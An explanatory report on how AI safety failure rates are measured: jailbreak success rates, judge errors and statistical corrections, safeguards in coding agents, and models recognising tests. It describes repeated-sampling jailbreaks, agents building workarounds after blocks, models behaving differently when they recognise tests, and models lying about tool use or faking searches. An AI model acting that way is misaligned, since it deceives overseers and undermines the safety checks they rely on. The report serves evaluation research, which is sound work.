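The average also hides differences between the tasks, which range from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI found a low success rate for stealing files and a high one for running a malicious program, which can enable many other attacks. An agent could improve its average by refusing to send the harmless email while remaining just as likely to run the malicious program.

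With enough attack attempts, counting the models that failed at least once, instead of the attempts that succeeded, can make every system look equally bad. CAISI describes a public competition in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models. Every model failed at least once, but none failed in more than 8.5% of attempts.

### When two rates can be compared

In a position paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Chouldechova and colleagues name conceptual coherence and measurement validity as the two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantity that an attack success rate is meant to estimate depends on the threat model and on how evaluators combine attempts into a result for each goal. For example, they may count a goal as reached if any of 50 attempts succeeds.

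One way to check conceptual coherence is to ask whether comparing the two target quantities would support the claim if both were known exactly. Measurement validity requires that the goals in the test represent the goals of interest and that the judge apply the intended criterion for success.

Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a failure of coherence with an earlier study of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 13B Chat, an old model from Meta. The study reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. It drew 392 responses per goal for its own method, eight under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. A scoring program selected the most promising response, and the goal counted as reached if that response succeeded. The study drew one response per goal for the rival method.

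If each response has a 1% chance of reaching a goal, at least one of 392 responses would reach it 98% of the time. A method could therefore score 0.89 and still be much weaker than the rival on any single response. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would use 392 of the 500 prompt variants the rival method produces on the way to its final one, and count a goal as reached if any of them works.

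It is also reasonable to compare attacks' success when they use equal resources, rather than an equal number of responses. An attacker with limited resources would care more about this comparison, and the rival's single final prompt took 500 steps of optimisation to produce. But the comparison would have to state the resources each attack used, and neither 0.89 nor 0.31 includes them.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether sampling settings made the models more vulnerable. They used 100 harmful prompts and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each setting. The success rate for single responses stayed near 0.2 under most settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At higher temperatures, many prompts worked less often, but more of the prompts that had almost never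 worked gained a small chance of success. Repeated attempts therefore succeeded on more prompts even though the average barely changed.

This makes plain repetition surprisingly effective. In a further test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests from another study to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests, while the other study had reported 31% for single responses. The best of the 17 jailbreaking methods in that study reached 88% over about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The judges differed, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, a jailbreaking method that needs 50 attempts to reach 60% may be no better than sending the unmodified request 50 times.

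Measurement validity can also fail because some of the 160 requests are not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Among the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's rules, seven borderline cases and two that the rules clearly allow. If a model helpfully answers an allowed request and the evaluator counts the answer as a successful attack, the success rate rises even though the model did nothing unsafe.

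Readers can rarely correct such comparisons, because few studies publish enough detail. The most useful record would list the number of attempts and successes for every goal. Readers could then calculate the success rate for any smaller number of attempts, as with the computer-use scenarios above, and leave out goals they consider harmless.

### From a small test to a large deployment

Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, while a widely used model may receive billions a day. If 1,000 test queries produce no failures, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, so the result is compatible with anything from 0 to 300 failures per 100,000 queries.

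*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) narrows this range by estimating each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If one query has a probability of one in a million and another has a probability of one in a billion, a test with one response per query would almost certainly record no failure for either, even though the first is a thousand times more likely to cause one.

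They then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in the test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*,

−log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*⁻ᵃ

where *c* and *a* are constants that Jones and colleagues fit to the ten highest probabilities. Suppose *Q* is one in 100 million for the top query in 100 and one in a million for the top query in 1,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, or by a quarter. If it shrinks by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in queries, *Q* will be about one in 32,000 for the top query in 10,000 and one in 2,400 for the top query in 100,000.

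The chance of at least one failure at deployment depends on all the queries together. If query *i* has elicitation probability *pᵢ* and gets one response, that chance is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

When all the probabilities are equal, this reduces to the formula for repeated attempts. For example, if each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

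To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries that asked older Claude models for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used a small part of each set to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger part. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the queries instead of only those with the highest probabilities, was too low 72% of the time.

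A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 for the worst query counts as close even if the true value is one in 100 or one in 10,000. Most of the tests also measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test that sampled complete responses, Jones and colleagues predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time, and they were right in 75% of cases.

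The largest deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test, but extrapolating from thousands of queries to billions is a million-fold jump. The method also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. That may be reasonable for ordinary use if a developer draws test queries from recent traffic, but it doesn't hold for adaptive attackers.

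## Judges and labels

Every failure rate depends on a judge deciding which cases were failures, and judges make mistakes. A judge accurate enough for a red-team set can be useless on ordinary traffic, where its false alarms may greatly outnumber real failures.

### Experts, users, rules and models

Policy experts usually set the standard for other judges. They read each case and apply a written policy. This is slow and expensive, and the experts don't always agree.

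Users label an agent's actions whenever they approve or refuse one, as employees did in some of the sessions that produced Anthropic's set of 52 dangerous actions. These labels take no extra work to collect, but a user may refuse a safe action after changing their mind, or approve a dangerous one without reading it.

Rules work best when a failure leaves a definite trace. In a simulated workplace, for example, a program can check whether the agent sent an email to the attacker. Text is harder to judge by rule. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which a judge that matches fixed phrases detected no successes for one jailbreaking method, while another judge gave success rates as high as 43% on some models.

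Many large tests use language models as judges. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) covers 31 models. Three judge models vote on each response, and people decide the cases that the vote leaves uncertain.

Anthropic's 2025 public demo of Constitutional Classifiers also used a model, Claude, to grade answers. Claude checked whether each answer shared enough detail with one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic later found that Claude had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. If an ungraded submission counts as a failed attack, the measured success rate is too low.

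In most of these cases the participants ran the grader again. Anthropic estimates that regrading would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions, which would barely affect a success rate. It could affect the demo's main result, because only four people passed all eight questions and one wrong grade could have added someone to that group or removed someone from it. Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two participants who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

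### Severity and partial success

Even a perfect judge needs a definition of failure. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* counts a response as unsafe if it offers any advice or workaround for an unsafe request. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) is much stricter, counting a jailbreak as successful only if one model labels the exchange unsafe and another rates it at least 4 on a five-point scale of harm.

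The threshold for counting an answer as harmful can decide which of two systems looks safer. If system A often gives mildly harmful answers, while system B gives fewer harmful answers but more of the worst kind, B looks safer under a low threshold and A looks safer under a high one.

| What counts as a success | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 2 or more | 60% | 30% |
| Score of 3 or more | 40% | 25% |
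| Score of 4 or more | 15% | 20% |
| Score of 5 only | 5% | 12% |
| Partial credit, from 0 for a score of 1 to a full success for a score of 5 | 30% | 22% |

Partial credit uses all the scores, but it treats four answers with a score of 2 as equal to one answer with a score of 5, even though four vague hints may be far less dangerous than one complete set of instructions. If evaluators publish the share of answers at each score, readers can choose their own threshold.

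Some requests are labeled wrongly before the model answers them. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, checked ten political requests, and only one was a clear violation. Most of the borderline requests are questions about whether a model *can* do something forbidden, such as write scripts for calling voters, and a model can answer yes without doing it.

Suppose a model refuses the one clear violation among these ten requests and answers the other nine. Its attack success rate is 90% if every answer counts as a success and 0% if only answers to clear violations count. The study that introduced these requests reported success rates above 80% in this category on two GPT models, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

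### How judge errors change a rate

Let *r* be the true failure rate. Let *t* be the judge's true positive rate, the share of real failures that it counts, and let *g* be its false positive rate, the share of other cases that it wrongly counts as failures. Then

measured rate = *t* × *r* + *g* × (1 − *r*)

The table applies this to a judge that counts 90% of real failures and 2% of everything else.

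| True rate | Real failures counted | Other cases counted | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1% | 46% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 1.98% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 1.998% | 2.1% |

At a true rate of 50%, which is typical of a red-team set, the judge's errors make the measured rate slightly too low. At 0.1%, which is more typical of traffic, the measured rate is about 21 times the true one, and about 96% of the counted failures are judge errors. The two kinds of error cancel when the true rate is *g* / (*g* + 1 − *t*), which is one in six for this judge. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above.

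A judge that passes a check on one set can therefore fail on another. *Robustness of Vision Language Models Against Split-Image Harmful Input Attacks* (2026) compared a model judge with human labels on 375 responses. The judge wrongly counted 8.89% of the safe responses as unsafe and missed 7.92% of the unsafe ones. The judge's labels gave an attack success rate of 62.1%, close to the 64.0% from human labels, because the 12 false alarms offset most of the 19 misses. If a better defence reduced the true rate to 5% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the measured rate would be about 13%.

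Judge errors can distort a classifier's miss rate even more. In the first two-by-two table, a classifier blocked 90 of 100 harmful actions and allowed 98,901 harmless ones. If the example judge labelled all 100,000 actions, it would wrongly label as harmful 1,978 of the harmless actions that the classifier allowed. These would count as misses, and the classifier's measured miss rate would be 95% instead of 10%. This assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the classifier's decisions. If the judge overlooks the same harmful actions as the classifier, the measured miss rate leaves out those misses.

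Repeated attempts also increase the effect of a judge's false positives. Suppose evaluators make 50 attempts at each goal and count the goal as reached if the judge labels any attempt a success. If every attempt fails and the judge has a false positive rate of 2%, with independent errors, the evaluators would still count about 64% of the goals as reached.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared model judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that standard judges greatly overstate attack success. It also warns that an attack may seem better only because it produces more responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes. An automated attacker that keeps whatever the judge counts as a success will tend to find such responses.

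Voting can help if the judges make different mistakes, but not if they all make the same ones. If three independent judges each have a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%, a majority vote has a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 0.12%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the vote would measure about 0.22%, which is still double the true rate but much closer to it than the 2.1% a single judge would measure.

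### Equal accuracy and unequal errors

Using the same judge for two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured attack success rates are 60% and 46%.

These figures imply the following error rates.

| | Real successes counted | Failed attacks counted as successes | Measured rate |
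|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 90% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Second system | 76% | 16% | 0.46 |

On the first system, the judge mostly errs by counting failed attacks as successes, while on the second it more often misses successful attacks. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour of the older model Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. In another comparison from the study, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The two judges' results rank the models' safety in opposite orders, so either at least one ranking is wrong or the judges are measuring different things.

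Attacks can also affect how a judge labels answers. Some jailbreaks add meaningless text that confuses the target model, which may then invent an answer that looks harmful but is useless. If the judge counts such answers as successes, the jailbreak will seem more effective than one that produces clear refusals when it fails.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Evaluators who know a judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

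true rate = (measured rate − *g*) / (*t* − *g*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which shows that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. For the example judge, the correction turns 46% back into 50%, and 2.088% (the unrounded traffic rate) back into 0.10%.

When failures are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false positive rate. If the evaluators assume a false positive rate of 1.9% instead of 2%, the corrected traffic rate rises from 0.10% to about 0.21%. If they assume 2.1%, it falls below zero. The corrected red-team rate stays at about 50% in all three cases. Bristol Vaccine Centre's *single test*, a guide to the method, notes that the correction fails when the measured rate is below the false positive rate or above the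 true positive rate, and that exact error rates are very hard to obtain.

To measure a false positive rate of 2% to within 0.1 percentage points, evaluators would need about 75,000 human-labeled harmless cases. Having people check only the cases that the judge flags takes far fewer labels. In 100,000 exchanges with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a judge with a 2% false positive rate and a 90% true positive rate flags about 2,088, of which 90 are real failures. Dividing 90 by the true positive rate gives the correct total of 100. This method doesn't require the judge's false positive rate, but it still requires the true positive rate, which is as hard to measure as a classifier's miss rate.

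Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to model judges and give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Let *q* be the measured rate on *n* cases. Suppose people have also labelled *n*₁ real failures and *n*₀ other cases to estimate *t* and *g*. Before some small-sample adjustments, the squared standard error of the corrected rate is

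[*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)²*g*(1 − *g*)/*n*₀ + *r*²*t*(1 − *t*)/*n*₁] / (*t* − *g*)²

With 1,000 judged cases and 100 human labels of each kind, the corrected red-team rate is 50%, plus or minus about 5 percentage points. For traffic, the rate is 0.1%, plus or minus about 3.3 points. Nearly all of the traffic margin comes from uncertainty about *g*, so judging more traffic would barely reduce it.

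Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then dividing the remaining human labels between failures and non-failures to get the shortest interval. Under their rule, the example red-team set would need about half as many non-failures as failures, and traffic would need about 21 times as many.

They also ask when a corrected judge is better than the same number of human labels alone. If the true rate is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of case, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

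The requirement is much stricter for rare failures. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, calibrating the example judge with human labels gives an estimate with about 25 times the variance of one obtained by labelling a random sample of traffic.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the judge's rate on all cases and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a random sample. Suppose a judge labels 46% of 10,000 red-team responses as successes. People label a random sample of 200 responses and find 100 successes, while the judge found 92 in the same sample. The judge's rate was 4 percentage points too low on the sample, so the corrected rate is 50%.

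This method doesn't need separate estimates of *t* and *g*, but the human-labelled cases must be a random sample of the cases in question. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods in simulations and on Chatbot Arena's human preferences between pairs of models. In the simulations, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the basic method's. With a judge that was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

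On the real data, Chen and colleagues used human labels for 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons in each pair. They calculated 90% intervals and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Average width of the interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |

PPI++ is clearly the best of the three, but the judges may not have added much. By the rough formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone give a confidence interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were weak, with false positive rates between 26% and 56%, so they provided little information for any method to use.

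A better judge can save a lot of labelling when failures are common. If the judged set is very large, PPI++ reduces the variance of an estimate based on human labels alone by the fraction

*r*(1 − *r*)(*t* − *g*)² / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

For the example judge, this is 78% at a true rate of 50%, which is equivalent to having about four and a half times as many human labels. At a true rate of 0.1%, it is about 4%. Prediction-powered inference avoids the worst instability of the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it can't make an ordinary random sample informative about rare failures.

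It also can't be used to transfer a correction from one setting to another. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the true rate differs between the human-labelled cases and the cases under test. If evaluators measured the judge's error on the red-team set and used it to correct the traffic rate, they would add 4 points to the measured 2.1% and report about 6.1%, when the true rate is 0.1%.

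The Rogan–Gladen correction doesn't have this problem as long as *t* and *g* stay the same. But the harmless cases in a red-team set are mostly failed attacks, while those in traffic are ordinary conversations, so a judge could easily have different false positive rates on the two. In traffic, a difference of 0.1 percentage points in that rate is enough to double the corrected estimate.

### Correcting a comparison

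Differences in a judge's errors can make a corrected comparison worse than an uncorrected one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. All the estimates below use Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma, in points | 95% interval |
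|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Assuming the same error rates for both models made an already wrong estimate much worse. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its interval still excluded the true value.

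Youden's J, the difference *t* − *g*, was a partial warning sign here. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell failures from other cases. It was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report J for each model, with confidence intervals, and make weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

An acceptable J doesn't guarantee that a correction will work. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, but the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. J also doesn't measure how rare failures are. The example judge has a J of 0.88 both on the red-team set, where the correction works well, and on traffic, where it fails.

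## Versions, safeguards and awareness of being tested

Two figures aren't comparable if the evaluators tested different systems, even with a perfect judge. A product name such as "Claude Code auto mode" covers several parts. Developers change these parts over time, and evaluators often replace some of them to make a test possible.

| What can differ | How it can change a failure rate |
|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model may attempt fewer harmful actions, or better disguised ones |
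| Classifier model | Another model given the same instructions may miss different cases |
| Prompt | A reworded instruction can make the agent bolder or the classifier stricter |
| Tools | An agent that can't run commands can't delete files with one |
| Surrounding software | It decides what the classifier sees and which actions skip it |
| Safeguards | Evaluators may switch them off to study the model alone |
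| Account-level monitoring | An attacker who loses an account gets fewer attempts |

### Different systems under one name

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, compare Caper, their guard for coding agents, with several others, including one that their results table calls "Claude Code Auto Mode". They ran that guard in Anthropic's official program with Anthropic's rules and classifier prompt. But they used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, neither of which is an Anthropic model. They also disabled the program's built-in skills, automatic memory and connections to outside tool servers.

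Caper and "Claude Code Auto Mode" both ran inside Claude Code with the same agent and classifier model, so a difference between their results comes from the method of approval. But the rate for "Claude Code Auto Mode" shows how Anthropic's rules and prompt work with other companies' models, so it isn't a second measurement of the classifier behind Anthropic's 17%.

The choice of agent alone can change a result greatly. Wu and colleagues ran two unguarded agents on SABER, a set of coding tasks in which carelessly doing what the user asks causes harm. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 19.7% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 52.7%.

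Sometimes evaluators can't keep the software constant. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar et al., 2026) tested twelve models on 89 command-line tasks, using Claude Code for the four Claude models. Three of these ran on version 2.1.206. Anthropic released the fourth, Claude Opus 5, after those runs had finished, and the older software didn't recognise its name, so every request failed before the model could respond. The researchers used version 2.1.220 for Opus 5 instead of repeating all the earlier runs. Any difference between Opus 5 and the other Claude models could therefore come partly from the software.

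### When the software matters

A difference in set-up doesn't always change the result. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested models on 45 difficult software repairs and repeated many runs unchanged to see how much results vary by chance. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code completed 36, 35 and 35 of the repairs in three identical runs. Separately removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line, and using a year-old version of Claude Code each gave a result within one repair of those totals.

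Seven models were also run in three different programs. Switching programs changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the 45 tasks, the same share as repeating a run unchanged. Switching models changed the outcome of 26%.

This makes it less likely that the version difference in Davidovich and colleagues' study had a large effect, but it doesn't rule one out. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a difference of 13 percentage points only about half the time. They also found exceptions on particular models. On a set of 445 tasks, Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in one program than in the other two, apparently because that program didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit.

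Davidovich and colleagues found a much larger effect. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 71.9% of attempts in OpenAI's own program, Codex, but in 34.5% in xAI's Grok Build. Grok 4.5's success rate fell only from 82.0% in Grok Build to 76.8% in Codex. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a change of software will have little effect on one model because it had little effect on another.

Internet access also affected pass rates. In early runs that Liu and Han later discarded, DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 71% of attempts. Among the scored attempts, those that looked up the fix passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for those that never used the network.

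An agent's safety rate can also change while its coding pass rate stays the same. Suppose an agent loses access to the command line but fixes as many bugs as before by editing files directly. If the permission classifier reviews commands but not file edits, it now has almost nothing to review, and its miss rate on the agent's actions could change completely.

### Component rates and whole-system rates

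A component rate measures how one part of a system performs, such as the share of harmful actions that a classifier misses, while a whole-system rate measures the final outcome of the model, the classifier and everything else working together, such as the share of tasks that end in harm.

Wu and colleagues report both kinds of rate for Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows the effects to a model that decides whether to keep them. They tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that secretly damages a file. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the tasks, and 7.8% ended in harm. In most of the remaining 7.9%, the agent probably never ran the harmful command. Even without a guard, the same agent caused harm in only 71.6% of the tasks.

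The software also determines what happens after a safeguard intervenes. OpenAI's cybersecurity screening interrupted GPT-5.6 Sol in 43 of Davidovich and colleagues' trials. Codex automatically reconnects and retries, and 25 of those trials ran to completion, so a count of interruptions would overstate how many of Sol's tasks the screening stopped. Claude Code didn't retry refused requests, so every refusal by a Claude model ended the trial.

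After a block, an agent may also look for another way to reach its goal. Davidovich and colleagues restricted network access, file changes and administrator rights, then read 200 records of GPT-5.6 Luna working under these limits. The limits raised costs, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds. Those workarounds served legitimate tasks, but an agent that persisted in the same way after a correct block could give the classifier several more chances to make a mistake.

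The model that answers a request may not be the one in the product name. When Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers flag a request, Anthropic has Claude Opus 4.8 answer it by default. Davidovich and colleagues kept that default, and Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests in their "Claude Fable 5" runs. At least one Opus 4.8 answer appeared in 27.6% of trials, compared with the 20.9% that Anthropic reports for the same benchmark. The result fairly describes what a customer gets, but not Fable 5 alone.

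Two customers may get different safeguards. An OpenAI programme gives enrolled organisations more freedom for verified security work, but Davidovich and colleagues' organisation wasn't enrolled. An enrolled organisation running the same tasks with the same model would probably see fewer interruptions.

Evaluators sometimes remove safeguards deliberately. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The figures show what the model does when those classifiers don't intervene, which helps in judging how much depends on them. They aren't the rate for the released product, which has classifiers and may use a later version of the model. Multiplying the figures by a classifier's published miss rate can give the deployed rate only if that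 miss rate applies to the same kinds of action.

Account-level monitoring is especially easy to leave out of a test because it works over many sessions. A red-teamer with a protected test account may therefore get many more attempts than an ordinary attacker, whose account the developer would suspend.

### Models that recognise tests

Even when a test uses the same system that customers use, the measured rate can be misleading if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. It may recognise a test from an exam-style question, an invented company or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py. The model may then be more careful than usual if it has learned that evaluators reward caution, or less careful if it concludes that nobody in the scenario is real.

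If *s* is the share of test cases that the model recognises, then

measured rate = *s* × (failure rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *s*) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises as tests and 10% of all others. If it recognises 95% of a test set, the measured rate is 1.45%, although the rate in ordinary use would be close to 10%.

A model's ability to recognise tests can also change between versions. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that recognition of tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. For the hypothetical model above, that rise would lower the measured rate from 9.8% to 8.1%. A developer could mistake this for an improvement in safety, even though the model's behaviour in ordinary use was unchanged.

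How often a model recognises tests depends on how researchers measure it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used three measures on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For the first, they showed complete records of its work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. For the second, a monitor checked whether GPT-5.2's written reasoning said it was being tested for good behaviour, and for the third, whether the reasoning discussed how somebody might be overseeing or scoring it. They applied these measures to real conversations, several standard tests, and simulated conversations in which GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to real users' messages.

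| | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions such a test | Reasoning discusses oversight or scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

A model that can recognise a test isn't necessarily thinking about it while working. The separate copy identified every SWE-Bench record as a test, but GPT-5.2 never wrote while working that its behaviour was being tested. A model may also notice a test without writing that it has, so the second and third columns are minimum estimates. None of the three measures shows how much recognition changed the failure rate.

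### Tests built from real conversations

Researchers can make a test hard to recognise by building it from records of real use. OpenAI researchers described this approach in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (December 2025), and Williams and colleagues developed it further in 2026. They take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for each kind of failure, and the share that fail is the forecast of how often the new model will fail in that way after release.

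A test can use real messages and still be unrepresentative. OpenAI notes that many of its older tests also draw on real traffic. One of them, Challenging Prompts, consists of messages that had made earlier models fail, so its failure rate doesn't represent ordinary traffic. Random sampling removes that problem, but only for the traffic it covers. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attachments.

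The method is harder to apply to agents, because an agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. In tests based on coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a judge model saw pairs of sessions, one real and one imitated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when the imitator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had tuned the imitator against this same kind of check, so a different judge might spot the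 imitation more easily.

Researchers outside a company usually can't see its traffic. Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. WildChat is old, and OpenAI points out that chats people volunteered may not represent more sensitive uses.

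### Forecasts checked after release

Williams and colleagues also checked their forecasts against what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, they used conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.2, to predict the rates of 20 kinds of failure. They then applied the same grading to about 700,000 GPT-5.4 replies from the second and third weeks after its release.

The team publicly registered its forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered final forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

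The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for six of the 20 categories. The last column shows what a developer would have predicted by assuming nothing would change.

| Failure | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
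| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

Fifteen of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate, and the other five were too low. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. It happened 21 times as often as forecast.

Assuming that rates would not change did nearly as well. This assumption came within a factor of two in 13 categories, and its worst error was only about fivefold. Williams and colleagues' forecasts did not beat it overall on the statistical score they had chosen in advance. The forecasts did beat it in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

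The simulation compares more favourably with Challenging Prompts. Over three releases, it correctly predicted in 20 of 27 cases whether a failure would become more or less common, compared with 16 for Challenging Prompts. Among the 13 cases with large changes, the simulation was right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates, but this mostly shows that the method distinguishes common failures from rare ones, since some categories are a hundred times as common as others.

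To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations and compared their failure rates with those of the original replies. The users' messages were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation or from chance. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation, not from changes in what users asked. If the simulation had matched the real service perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. The researchers attribute much of the mismatch to generating the replies with different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this.

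The same grading model produced both the forecast and the observed rate, so if it misses a certain kind of failure in both, the check can make the forecast look accurate when both rates are too low. A simulation, like any random sample, may also contain no examples of very rare failures.

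## Claude Code's auto mode measured in eight ways

Between March and August 2026, Anthropic and one group of outside researchers published eight results for Claude Code's auto mode. They range from no successful attacks in 720 attempts to a miss rate of 81%. Auto mode changed during those months, but most of the spread comes from differences in the cases tested, what counted as dangerous, and how much of the system each test covered.

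### How auto mode decides

Without auto mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Users approve 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's March post on auto mode, and 97% according to its August post. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Auto mode is meant to be safer than no checks and less tiresome than constant approvals.

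Many actions never reach the auto mode classifier. Reading and searching files can't change anything, so these actions run without review. Actions that the user's settings specifically allow also skip the classifier, as do edits to files inside the project folder, because users can inspect and undo those edits with version control. The classifier reviews the rest, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

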